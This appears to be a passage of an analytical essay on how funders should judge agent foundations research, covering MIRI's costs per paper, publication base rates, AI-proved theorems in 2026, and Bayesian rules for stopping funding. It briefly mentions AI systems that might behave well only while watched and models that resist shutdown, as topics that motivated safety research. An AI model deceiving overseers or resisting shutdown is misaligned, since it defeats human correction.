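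Soares counted ten papers on MIRI's technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. Open Philanthropy put MIRI's expenses for 2015 at $1.65 million. At that rate, MIRI would have spent about $2.06 million over the fifteen months, or roughly $206,000 per paper.

That sum covers everything MIRI did. *2015 in review* (Malo 2016) reports that MIRI also moved to larger offices that year, hosted six summer workshops, ran six research retreats and supported a forecasting project called AI Impacts. MIRI's researchers and collaborators also wrote 139 posts on a new research forum, which are not included in the count of papers.

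The cost per paper also depends on which papers one counts. MIRI lists 14 publications for 2015, including two historical case studies and a bibliography, which works out at $118,000 each. Only four papers from that year appeared in academic conference proceedings, and counting only those gives about $413,000 each. In 2018, MIRI spent $3.75 million and listed two papers, or almost $1.9 million per paper. By then MIRI was putting much of its effort into research it kept private, so the 2018 figure mainly reflects what MIRI chose to publish.

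Timing also complicates paper counts. Some of the 2015 papers reported work from 2014 or earlier, and some 2015 results came out in 2016 or not at all. Soares's fifteen-month period ends about six months before logical induction appeared. If included, logical induction would count as one more paper, or as three, because MIRI lists the full version, an abridged version and the conference paper separately.

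The cost of logical induction is a more useful measure. MIRI spent about $3 million in total from January 2015 to September 2016, if its 2016 spending matched its projections. Even if nothing else MIRI did in those months had any value, the theorem cost no more than that, apart from earlier work it drew on. Whether $3 million was a good price depends on the theorem's value, which we can't determine by counting papers.

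### A fair comparison with computer science

Someone who later looked into publication counts estimated that Norwegian computer scientists each write half a paper to one paper a year. He thought MIRI produced peer-reviewed technical work at about the same rate.

MIRI's hiring dates allow a rough check of its output per researcher. It started 2015 with three researchers and ended with six, after one of the original three moved into management. It averaged roughly four researchers over the year and published four papers in conference proceedings, or about one per researcher. This somewhat overstates their output, because MIRI also paid part-time associates at other institutions, some of whom co-authored the papers.

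MIRI looks more expensive when the comparison is in money. To match MIRI's cost per conference paper, a university researcher would have to cost $206,000 a year if they wrote half a paper a year, or $413,000 if they wrote one. The higher figure would be a lot for one theorist, even including a share of the university's buildings and administrators. But MIRI's budget also paid for the workshops and AI Impacts, and a university's budget also pays for teaching.

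A fair test would compare MIRI only with university groups in theoretical computer science, since the Norwegian figure includes people who write software and run experiments. It would count papers at conferences of similar standing, exclude the time academics spend teaching, and include the students who do much of a university group's work for low pay.

Mathematical safety research can be expensive when a group has its own offices, events and fundraising, although some supporters think it is extremely cheap because it needs little programming or computing power. MIRI's spending in 2015 came to about $400,000 per core researcher. An independent researcher with a small grant costs far less; Wentworth's 2021 grant was $35,000.

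Even a perfect comparison would only show whether MIRI produced papers at a reasonable price. In its reply to Wiblin, MIRI predicted that its published output would look like "round pegs shoved into square holes" whether or not it was doing its job well. MIRI has few papers, so this belief suits it. But if the belief is true, a low count is about as likely when MIRI is doing its job well as when it isn't, and should hardly change a funder's mind.

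### What the four names leave out

People know these four bodies of work partly because they went well, so a funder who judges the field by them will overestimate how often such research succeeds. To correct for this, the funder needs to count everything researchers tried, including what they gave up.

One estimate comes from MIRI's list of publications, which has 58 entries for 2014 to 2021. About 35 of them look from their titles like separate pieces of technical or conceptual research. The others include forecasts, essays on ethics, research agendas, introductions and second versions of the same paper. Four of the 35 belong to bodies of work in the table: *Logical Induction*, *Embedded Agency*, *Cartesian Frames* and the paper on factored sets. Kosoy's forerunner of infra-Bayesianism is a fifth, which brings the share to about one in seven.

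The list omits whatever never became a paper, so Malo's review of 2015 is a useful supplement. It describes about a dozen lines of technical work, depending on how one divides them. At least four of these led to no paper on MIRI's list:

- MIRI explored ways to use the length of proofs to work out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. It rejected them after Sam Eisenstat disproved both versions of a conjecture by Garrabrant.
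- Fallenstein and others studied "modal universes", toy worlds described in the logic of provability. Malo called the wider project MIRI's most novel work on decision theory that year and expected one or two papers.
- Patrick LaVictoire and others applied a related theory to bargaining.
- MIRI wanted to hire one or two specialists to build tools in type theory, a branch of logic that programmers use. An intern worked on the project in the meantime.

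The list also omits Soares's solution to the 2014 problem of trusting one's successors, for which he promised a paper in 2018. Some of this work may appear in forum posts or in later papers under other names. But a funder who looked only at finished papers would miss about a third of what MIRI tried in 2015.

Of the remaining lines, one led to logical induction. Another, on reflective oracles, solved the grain of truth problem, which game theorists had posed in 1993. So at least two of a dozen lines produced a landmark result, meaning one that settled a previously stated problem. This rate is slightly better than one in seven, but 2015 was probably an unusually good year. According to Malo, MIRI had expected modest progress on logical uncertainty and the related problem of learning from inside the world, but made "sizable" progress.

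Counting problems gives a less flattering picture. In its reply to Wiblin, MIRI named five achievements that would count as important pieces of the puzzle. It wanted a satisfactory method, which could be too slow to run, for any of these:

- reasoning under logical uncertainty;
- finding the best available decision;
- learning about an environment from inside it;
- identifying what an agent's goals refer to in a realistic model of the world;
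- reasoning about the behaviour of smarter reasoners.

MIRI admitted that it had not yet met any of its key targets. Logical induction met much of the first target within the year. Researchers have proposed partial answers to others, such as infra-Bayesian physicalism for learning from inside the world, but none is generally accepted as a solution.

Choosing cases by fame also leaves out some successes. In a 2019 paper in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*, Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources and used it to show that programs that can read each other's code can cooperate safely. In 2020 *The Journal of Philosophy* published "Cheating Death in Damascus", a paper on decision theory by Soares and Ben Levinstein. Neither result belongs to the four bodies of work in the table, but both passed journal review, which *Embedded Agency* and natural abstractions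 are not known to have done. "Cheating Death in Damascus" also slightly eases Dewey's 2017 worry that few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory.

### The same few people

The four cases are not independent because Garrabrant worked on all of them. He was the lead author of *Logical Induction*, co-wrote *Embedded Agency* and developed both of the theories that followed from it. He is also an author of five of the eight papers on MIRI's list from 2018 to 2021. He was one of four full-time researchers MIRI hired in 2015. The other three, LaVictoire, Taylor and Critch, have no new papers on the list after 2017.

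Their absence shows how much MIRI's published record depends on one person. If Garrabrant had taken another job in 2015, a funder looking back would probably see a much weaker programme. The others may have kept doing good work, since people leave organisations and publish elsewhere, and MIRI soon began to keep research private.

One can therefore count researchers rather than papers. At the end of 2015, MIRI had six core researchers and had paid six others as associates during the year. Three of the twelve, Garrabrant, Demski and Kosoy, later became lead authors on central works in the table. Three more, Critch, Taylor and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, co-wrote *Logical Induction* with Garrabrant. All three lead authors had been associates, so MIRI had found them before they were well known.

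Three lead authors among twelve researchers is a high proportion for such ambitious research, but choosing the cases in hindsight inflates it. The table includes infra-Bayesianism because Kosoy's work became known. If she had stopped in 2019 and somebody else had founded a famous theory, the table would list that person instead, perhaps someone who had never worked with MIRI, such as Wentworth.

### A small part of a growing field

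A decade ago, mathematical work on idealised agents made up much of technical AI safety. The rest of the field has grown since then. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022, and another 500 worked on non-technical questions such as policy.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* covers the year to 30 November 2025. Its authors collected more than 2,000 links to papers, posts and organisations and kept about 700. They sorted these by research agenda, and four of the agendas fall within agent foundations as most people use the term:

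| Agenda | Outputs listed |
|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 10 |
| Natural abstractions | 10 |
| The learning-theoretic agenda, which includes infra-Bayesianism | 6 |
| Tiling agents, on whether an agent can trust its successors | 4 |

These add up to 30 outputs, or about 4 per cent of the links kept, though the same work can appear under more than one agenda. The review lists 44 outputs for sparse coding alone, a method for breaking a neural network's internal activity into recognisable pieces.

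The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. They admit that they mostly capture work on problems already clear enough to write a paper about, which biases the count against preparadigmatic research. A commenter found that the three outputs listed for one company, AE Studio, had working links but invented titles, and suspected that a language model had written them. The reviewers replied that they had written the review themselves and explained where they used such models. The totals are good enough to show that agent foundations is a small share of the field, but not to measure small changes in that share.

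Output counts are useless for comparing productivity, because a forum post and a year of experiments each count as one output. The reviewers estimate that three people work on the learning-theoretic agenda, which makes two outputs per person. For reverse engineering, which tries to work out what the parts of a network do, they estimate 100 to 200 people and list 33 outputs. These figures would make Kosoy and her colleagues on the learning-theoretic agenda 6 to 12 times as productive as the people doing reverse engineering, which is not credible.

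Agent foundations is so small that a funder with a large safety budget could support every full-time researcher in the field without noticeably reducing its other grants. This makes the research easier to sustain, but the low cost isn't evidence that the research works, and the same argument for funding applies to any neglected idea.

### Did theory show engineers what to study?

In 2023 David Manheim argued that foundational research was still worth funding, even though large language models had drawn most of the field towards experiments. His main historical claim was that many machine-learning safety projects investigate problems that foundational researchers identified years earlier, and draw at least partly on that research. He conceded that the connections might be "more conceptual than direct". Manheim has some stake in the question, since he wrote a paper with Garrabrant in 2018.

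He also argued that the research takes little away from other safety work, because money was no longer the main constraint on making language models safe and people who are good at this kind of mathematics are not always good at machine learning.

A reader noted that Manheim gave no examples of the influence he claimed. Another thought a few good examples would prove his case, and without them it was easy to stay sceptical. Manheim then traced much of the work on understanding the insides of neural networks to concern about deceptive AI, and the study of "goal misgeneralisation" to Goodhart's law. His critic answered that the early work on deception and Goodhart's law was not mathematical, so it could not show that mathematics had been useful. Manheim replied that the critic was reading "mathematical" too narrowly, and that almost all current work in agent foundations continued the research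 he had in mind.

Their disagreement matters to a funder because grants for theorems and careful essays pay for different work. If the essays had all the influence, their success is a poor argument for funding more theorems.

Each example also needs a counterfactual test. Would the later researchers have studied the problem anyway, at about the same time?

**Goodhart's law and goal misgeneralisation.** Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it, as when a school judged by exam results teaches only what is in the exam. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart and did not originate in AI safety. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. For example, a system trained to leave mazes whose exit is always a green door might run to the nearest green object when the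 exit is red. The trainers correctly rewarded it for leaving the maze, so their measure was not at fault.

This example gives Manheim's argument little support. Goodhart's law covers it if greenness is treated as a measure of where the exit is, but a reading that broad would also cover most failures of training. Engineers could also have discovered the problem by moving the door. Research on learned optimisation is a closer precursor, though it too was mostly conceptual.

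If a system might behave well only while people are watching, testing its behaviour isn't enough, so safety researchers have a reason to study how neural networks work internally. People in and around MIRI were among those who worried about deception early. But engineers also want to understand networks so that they can fix and improve them, and scientists are curious about them, so this field would very likely exist without any warnings about deception. The warnings may have brought in more people and money sooner, which would be valuable, but it is hard to say how much sooner.

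**Corrigibility and resistance to shutdown.** Manheim didn't use this example, but its early steps are better documented. A corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong wrote a technical report on corrigibility for MIRI in 2014 and presented it at a workshop the next year. Armstrong then wrote "Safely Interruptible Agents" with Laurent Orseau, who was not on MIRI's staff, and they presented it at a leading conference in 2016. In 2017 Ryan Carey examined whether an approach from Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley would make a system corrigible. By 2025, Arb Research's review listed nine outputs under corrigibility and mentioned that researchers test AI models for resistance to shutdown.

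The first two papers share authors, and MIRI's list includes all three. Their link to tests on current models is less certain. People imagined machines that refuse to be switched off long before MIRI existed, and a tester needs no theory to tell a model to stop and see whether it does. The early papers probably influenced how researchers think about a solution more than they influenced the tests, because they were about what kind of agent would have no reason to resist.

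There is also some evidence of broader influence. Malo reports that *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a document attached to a well-known 2015 open letter, cited MIRI prominently. The document plausibly helped newcomers choose problems, but the citation doesn't show that anyone changed their plans because of it. A funder could find out more by asking the people who ran the later experiments what they had read and what they would have done had they not read it.

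Corrigibility is the most convincing of the three examples, yet it was the only area where MIRI made less progress in 2015 than it had expected. Malo wrote that the effort had produced no big breakthroughs and that the problem might be less tractable than MIRI had thought. MIRI's influence there seems to have come from stating the problem clearly rather than from solving it. This history gives a funder some reason to support people who notice and define problems early, but much less reason to expect that engineers will use the theorems.

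## How often theoretical research produces results

Theorists' influence on engineers takes years to appear and is hard to prove, so funders usually judge them by earlier results, such as papers, citations and theorems. To do this, funders need to know how much of each is normal. The obvious comparison is with mathematicians, who publish slowly.

### Papers per year

*The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics* (American Mathematical Society, 2015) reports how often two groups of prizewinning mathematicians published. Of 40 young mathematicians who won Sloan Fellowships in 2005 and 2006, 70 per cent had averaged two papers a year or fewer over the previous five years. The same was true of half of the 22 generally more senior mathematicians who won Guggenheim Fellowships between 2002 and 2006. Those 22 had 274 publications between them, an average of about 2.5 a year each if all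 the publications date from the five years before each award.

The AMS wrote this to persuade people outside mathematics to judge mathematicians by the quality of their papers rather than how often they publish, so it had a reason to choose figures that make a short publication list look respectable. But the figures cover some of the most successful mathematicians in the country, and most of their colleagues probably publish less.

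Output is also very unequal. In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the publications of chemists and physicists and found that the number of people with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every hundred authors with one paper, about 25 have two, 11 have three, and one has ten. If nobody writes more than a hundred, this rule implies that about 61 per cent of authors write a single paper, while the 6 per cent who write ten or more produce nearly half of all papers. Output in mathematics is similarly unequal. Jerrold Grossman analysed the AMS's database of publications and found that the median author had written two papers and the mean was about seven.

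Two papers a year is a poor target for agent foundations. According to the AMS, a typical article makes a considerable advance on a mathematical question. That requires a question that has already been formulated, and Altair is still trying to settle what an optimiser is. Academics also need papers to keep their jobs, and many have students to help write them, while few people in agent foundations hold academic posts. Given these differences, MIRI's rate of about one conference paper per researcher in 2015 looks ordinary.

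The inequality probably carries over better, because it doesn't depend on a field having agreed problems. If MIRI had drawn its twelve 2015 researchers at random from authors whose output follows Lotka's rule, it would have had only slightly better than even odds of getting at least one from the top 6 per cent. MIRI didn't hire at random, but a group that small can look productive or unproductive because of one person, and Garrabrant may have been that person.

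### How long recognition takes

Andrew Critch posted his version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources as a preprint in February 2016, and *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in December 2019. A funder who reviewed MIRI in 2018 and counted only journal articles would have missed it, even though the preprint was already public. The preprint's date is the better guide to when Critch produced the result, since the journal's date only shows when readers could first rely on its referees.

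One paper isn't enough to establish a typical delay, but the AMS also describes publication in mathematics as much slower than in other sciences, since results rarely go out of date before they are published.

Recognition can take longer still. Wolfgang Glänzel, Balázs Schlemmer and Bart Thijs followed about 450,000 papers from 1980 over the next two decades. Only about 60 of them, or one in 7,500, were rarely cited in their first years but heavily cited later. That figure depends on the cutoff chosen. Qing Ke and three colleagues analysed some 22 million papers in 2015 and found a continuum of delays, with no natural boundary between these "sleeping beauties" and other papers. One of their examples is the 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, which physicists started citing heavily only in the 1990s.

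Only one paper in 7,500 is neglected at first and becomes important later, so the example of neglected geniuses is a weak defense of a neglected paper. But the rate is low partly because few papers ever become important. For funding decisions, it would be more useful to know whether important papers tend to start slowly.

The best evidence on this comes from *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016), which tracked citations to 1,056,936 articles published in 2001 across all disciplines. It treated a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, and gave more weight to combinations that were harder to make. In the long run, highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited 1 per cent, but over a short window novel papers were less likely to be among the most cited. Novel papers also tended to appear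 in less prestigious journals than expected, and their citations varied more.

This is a good reason not to give up on an unusual programme just because it has few citations after three years. But the greater variation includes many failures, and an unproductive programme can be as novel as a successful one, so the finding is no reason to expect such a programme to succeed. It also applies only loosely to agent foundations, because Wang and colleagues measured novelty from the journals in a reference list, whereas much of this field consists of forum posts that refer to other forum posts. And if only a handful of people work on a topic, even an excellent paper will have few citations early or late.

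### What longer support changes

If good work takes longer to recognise, longer grants might produce more of it. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tested this by comparing life scientists under two kinds of funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American charity, funds individual scientists. In the early 1990s, when the scientists in the study joined, it appointed investigators for five years at a time, was lenient at the first review, and withdrew support gradually if it did not renew them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds particular projects for three to five years, and a scientist whose project fails may well lose the funding.

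Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied on NIH grants. They weighted the second group to resemble the HHMI scientists before their appointments, then looked at how each group's output changed.

The HHMI investigators published about 39 per cent more than the comparison group, and about 96 per cent more papers in the top 1 per cent by citations. They also had more failures, with about 35 per cent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment.

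HHMI might have picked people who were already about to do well. Azoulay and colleagues answered that rising stars should not be failing more often. But failures rose by about as much as total output, so the failure rate per paper stayed roughly the same, which weakens their answer. The share of papers that became great successes rose by about 40 per cent (1.96 ÷ 1.39). HHMI also funds people generously, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of patience from the effect of money.

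The study is more useful for deciding how long an agent foundations grant should last than whether to make one. Every scientist in it had already done distinguished work, in a field where experiments show fairly quickly whether an idea is wrong. Freedom to fail helps such people take risks that sometimes succeed. In a field with nothing to find, the same freedom would only make the failure longer and more expensive, and the HHMI results don't show whether agent foundations is such a field. They lend some support to Hubinger's wish to give researchers like Wentworth "a sort of tenure", provided that the funder already trusts the researcher's record.

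### Two studies that looked back

In the 1960s two American agencies studied whether basic research produces practical results, and they reached opposite conclusions. The Department of Defense ran Project Hindsight, which Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson described in *Science* in 1967. Project teams examined 20 weapons systems, including missiles and aircraft, and identified about 700 research "events" that had made them better than their predecessors. They classified 91 per cent of the events as technology and 9 per cent as science. Nearly all of the science had a practical aim, and research without one accounted for two events, or about 0.3 per cent of the total.

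The National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, then commissioned its own study, TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science). It appeared in 1968 and covered five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a chemistry technique). TRACES classified about 70 per cent of the 341 events behind them as research with no practical mission, 20 per cent as research with one, and 10 per cent as development.

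Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each team looked. Hindsight went back about 20 years, roughly to the end of the Second World War, while TRACES went back about 50. In the TRACES cases, research without a practical mission was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation, and about 90 per cent of it was complete ten years before the innovation. A 20-year limit would therefore have removed much of the basic research from those histories and kept nearly all the development. Sherwin and Isenson acknowledged that basic science had been immensely valuable over 50 years or more.

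The length of the look-back doesn't fully explain why the findings differed, because the two teams also chose different kinds of innovation and counted different things as events. Each agency got a result that supported its own budget. A funder can still conclude from the two studies that almost any theory will look useless if it is judged too early.

MIRI published its agenda in December 2014, so agent foundations is about twelve years old. If it followed the schedule of the TRACES innovations, engineers would make most use of it between about 2034 and 2044. On that schedule, one would expect no practical use yet, whether or not the theory is good. The schedule is itself a problem for a funder who expects advanced AI sooner, and MIRI has also complained that the work is too slow.

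Neither study shows how often basic research succeeds, because both began with successes and worked backwards. Measuring a success rate would require starting with all the basic research of, say, 1930 and following it forwards, including the work that led nowhere. TRACES does show how long successful research took to lead to an innovation. The lack of a success rate matters even more for a preparadigmatic field, because the chemistry and physics behind the five innovations came mostly from researchers who already agreed on what counted as a result.

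### When machines prove the theorems

All of these rates come from a time when people had to find their own proofs, which changed quickly in 2026. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family answers one problem, about 9 per cent of the problems led to something publishable. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said that a result took, on average, the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

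In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding an earlier batch of ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total at its ordinary rates. MIRI spent up to $3 million over the period in which it produced logical induction. The $2,000 leaves out the cost of developing the model and the time of the people who prepared the manuscripts. The ten problems had also already been posed, and the model could draw on what others had written about them. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. But the difference is about three orders of magnitude, so even a large correction for these factors would leave a gap.

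OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October and withdrew three of them within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had broken an argument in one of the three, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported three withdrawals. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to prove correct or fixable but thought some of the proofs would contain errors, perhaps serious ones.

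Sutherland was mainly worried about results without a formal proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that roughly 42 per cent of the main results have such a proof. Some of the others are only partly checked. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), an outside survey of the release, initially found four or five families in which the Lean code covered companion results or supporting lemmas but not the main claim, though OpenAI has kept adding to the code.

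Lean can confirm that a complete proof establishes its formal statement, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the one in the manuscript. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) points out that one manuscript in OpenAI's collection requires a two-dimensional complex (a shape built from triangles), but the Lean version omits that requirement. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem by a different argument (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026)).

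People make the same kind of mistake. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), a team translated 50 published theorems into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. An AI audit then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. It also found 7 other cases where the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

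AI systems that check informal proofs are useful but miss errors. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a checker called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that had passed the company's internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held. In another case, twelve rounds of checks with leading models found no errors in a draft proof of a conjecture more than 55 years old, but OSVerify then found one.

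Understanding is much further behind. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. By late November, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had removed some technical difficulties from the number theorist Dongryul Kim's work, but he did not know whether anyone understood it (72news.ru's *FT*, 2026). Five physicists who vouched for OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of fundamental forces, had checked that its million lines of Lean code addressed the right problem, but they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*).

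The release contains errors, but probably too few to change the conclusion that theorems have become easier to produce, so a funder who counts theorems should expect the count to mean less. The likelihood ratio shows why. It is the probability of the evidence if a programme is productive, divided by its probability if the programme is barren. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a productive group once had a 60 per cent chance of proving five new theorems in two years, and a group with useless concepts had a 20 per cent chance. Five theorems would then have tripled a funder's odds that the group was productive. If both groups can now ask a model for proofs, the chances might be 95 and 90 per cent, and the same five theorems would raise the odds by only about 6 per cent. Whatever the exact numbers, the ratio must move towards 1 as proofs become easier for everyone.

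The danger is greatest where researchers choose their own definitions, as they do in agent foundations. A model can prove any number of correct theorems about a bad definition of an agent. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model invented some of the questions it answered, because those questions were so specific or ran against what experts believed. A count would be harder to inflate if it included only problems that someone else had already posed, though even that count is becoming weaker evidence now that models solve famous problems. In 2021, Garrabrant left open the question of whether an algorithm can always work out which variable comes first, which is precise enough to give to a model. An answer would still be useful, but it would be weaker evidence about Garrabrant's team than it would have been in 2021.

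None of this lowers the value of older theorems as evidence. In 2016 no machine could have proved that a logical inductor exists, and the researchers who proved it also had to find the definition. Finding definitions is still the hard part of the field. A formal proof that nobody understands can settle whether a conjecture is true, but MIRI's theorists were trying to become less confused, which requires someone to understand the result.

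## When a lack of results justifies cutting support

A funder who no longer trusts theorem counts can still look for landmark results, which settle a problem stated beforehand or which outsiders build on. These are rare, so even a good programme will go years without one. The funder has to decide how much each such year should lower their confidence in the programme, and how low that confidence can fall before they stop funding it.

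### What a silent year is worth

Suppose landmark results arrive at random, at an average rate of r per year. If we divide T years into n short intervals, the chance of a result in any one interval is about rT/n, so the chance of no results in all T years is about (1 − rT/n)ⁿ. As n grows, this approaches exp(−rT).

Suppose a productive programme gets a landmark result every four years on average (0.25 a year) and a barren one gets one every twenty years (0.05 a year). The barren programme still gets some because clever people sometimes settle a stated problem even when their main ideas are useless. Both rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured either one for agent foundations and the figures from other fields are mostly about papers and citations.

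A productive programme has a 47 per cent chance of going three years without a landmark result, and a barren one has an 86 per cent chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.55. For any number of years,

odds after T silent years = odds before × exp(−(0.25 − 0.05) × T).

A funder who starts at even odds and one who starts at 20 per cent would end up with these chances that the programme is productive:

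| Silent years | Starting at 50% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 12% |
| 5 | 27% | 8% |
| 10 | 12% | 3% |

*Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (Keller and Rady, 2010) models this kind of decision as a repeated choice between a safe payoff and a risky project whose successes arrive at either a high or a low rate. One example of a success in the paper is a completed paper in a longer research agenda. Confidence that the project has the high rate falls gradually while no successes arrive and jumps when one does. With the rates assumed here, one landmark result multiplies the odds of the high rate by five (0.25 ÷ 0.05), which offsets about eight years without one.

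In Keller and Rady's model, confidence also falls faster when people put more effort into the project. If the rates above are for a team of four, a year without results from one person working alone should count about a quarter as much. This adjustment is rough because researchers differ so much in output.

The calculation assumes that a productive programme that has gone five years without a result is no more likely to produce one in its sixth year than it was in its first. Researchers often feel that years of groundwork have brought them close to a result, and sometimes they are right, but a funder needs some evidence of the groundwork before giving credit for it.

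### Years that should not count

A funder should count only the years from which a result would be visible by now. If outsiders take three years to recognise a landmark result, five years without one count as two. A funder who started at even odds should then still put the chance that the programme is productive at 40 per cent, rather than the 27 per cent that counting all five years would give. A three-year lag is plausible, since Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem took nearly four years to get from preprint to journal. A funder who can get preprints reviewed doesn't have to wait as long.

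Years in which a group kept its research private are harder to evaluate. If the group would have withheld a landmark result, the lack of a published one doesn't show whether it found any, so the funder needs someone to review the private work.

### Why paper counts mislead

Papers appear much more often than landmark results, but barren groups write them too, so a paper count can be weak evidence that a group is productive. Suppose a productive group writes eight papers a year on average and a barren group of the same size writes six. If papers arrive at random, the productive group has a 14 per cent chance of writing exactly eight in a given year, and the barren group has a 10 per cent chance. Eight papers in a year would therefore give a likelihood ratio of only 1.35, which would raise the probability that a group is productive from 50 to 57 per cent.

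Waiting for the evidence to build up works only if the funder knows both averages very accurately. Five years at eight papers a year would give a likelihood ratio of about 4.5, roughly as strong as the evidence from a landmark result. But if the barren group really writes seven papers a year, the ratio falls to 1.4. Nobody knows these averages to within one paper, and a group can change its own count by splitting a long paper in two.

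Landmark results have an advantage because their assumed rates differ by a factor of five, so a moderate error in either rate matters less when a result arrives. They are also harder to produce on demand.

### Where to set the bar

How many years without results a funder should allow depends on how confident they need to be before cutting support. If they think a productive programme is worth ten times what it costs and an unproductive one is worth nothing, they break even at a 10 per cent chance that the programme is productive. In practice they should continue a little past that point, because another year of funding could produce a result that changes their mind.

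With a bar of 10 per cent, a funder who starts at even odds can allow 11 years without results, while one who starts at 20 per cent can allow only about four. Two reasonable people can therefore disagree about whether to stop after six such years without either misreading the record. They disagree because they started with different beliefs, so they would do better to argue about those than about the lack of results.

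Daniel Dewey's view gives some support for a bar as low as 10 per cent. He put only about a 10 per cent chance on MIRI's theory significantly helping people build safe AI, which is a somewhat different question, but he still wanted enough of the work to continue for people to find out. The bar can be even lower for a cheap programme, because there is less to lose.

The answer is very sensitive to the assumed rates. This table shows how many silent years it takes to reach 10 per cent:

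| Productive rate | Barren rate | Starting at 50% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 5 years | 2 years |
| 0.25 | 0 | 9 years | 3 years |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 11 years | 4 years |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 22 years | 8 years |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 44 years | 16 years |

How strongly each year without a landmark result counts against a programme depends only on the difference between the rates at which productive and barren programmes produce them. If productive programmes get one every ten years on average and barren ones every twenty, a whole career without one would not be enough to lower the probability that a programme is productive from 50 to 10 per cent.

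A funder who is unsure of the productive rate should also be more patient than one who is sure it equals the average. Suppose productive programmes come in two equally common kinds, a fast one with a rate of 0.40 and a slow one with a rate of 0.10, so the average is still 0.25. After ten years without results, the chance that the programme is productive is now 24 per cent, twice as high as before, and it takes 30 years to fall to 10 per cent. The lack of results soon rules out the fast kind but hardly distinguishes the slow kind from a barren programme.

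A funder can conclude fairly quickly from a lack of results that a programme isn't producing landmark results every two or three years, but ruling out that it is slow and valuable takes longer than one ordinary grant, or even several. A funder who wants to stop after five years therefore usually needs another reason, such as low confidence at the start, a poor expert review or a deadline.

### One programme or the whole field

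A funder may lose confidence in one programme without losing confidence in the field. Suppose a funder supports four programmes, each with a 50 per cent chance of being productive, and none produces a landmark result in three years. If the programmes are independent, each one's chance of being productive falls to 35 per cent, but the chance that at least one is productive is still 83 per cent.

Keller and Rady assume instead that either all the risky projects are good or all are bad. If that were true of agent foundations, three years without results from four programmes would be as much evidence against the field as twelve years without results from one. The chance that the field is productive would then be only 8 per cent.

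Failure in one programme can be a reason for more optimism about the others. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) models a search through infinitely many different projects, in which becoming more pessimistic about one always makes the searcher more optimistic about those not yet tried. A searcher who keeps failing eventually gives up in the standard model, which has a single project, but may never stop when there are many. In a simple case of the same effect, a funder is certain that exactly one of four approaches is sound and gives each a 25 per cent chance. If one of them falls to 10 per cent, the others must rise to 30 per cent on average.

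It is hard to justify certainty that one of the approaches to agent foundations will work. The programmes are also not independent, since Scott Garrabrant has worked on several of them and most of the researchers assume that one can understand agents mathematically before building them. But the lack of a theorem about natural latents is very weak evidence about whether infra-Bayesian learners can be made efficient. When a programme fails, the funder should ask whether it failed because of something the other programmes also depend on.

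When there are several funders, each can watch the results that the others pay for, so each has some reason to wait and let the others pay. Keller and Rady show that this leads to too little experimenting overall. They also find an opposite effect, in which someone continues past the point where they would have stopped alone, because a success might bring the others back. The few funders of agent foundations could reduce the waiting by agreeing to share the cost of a programme and its reviews.

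### When there is a deadline

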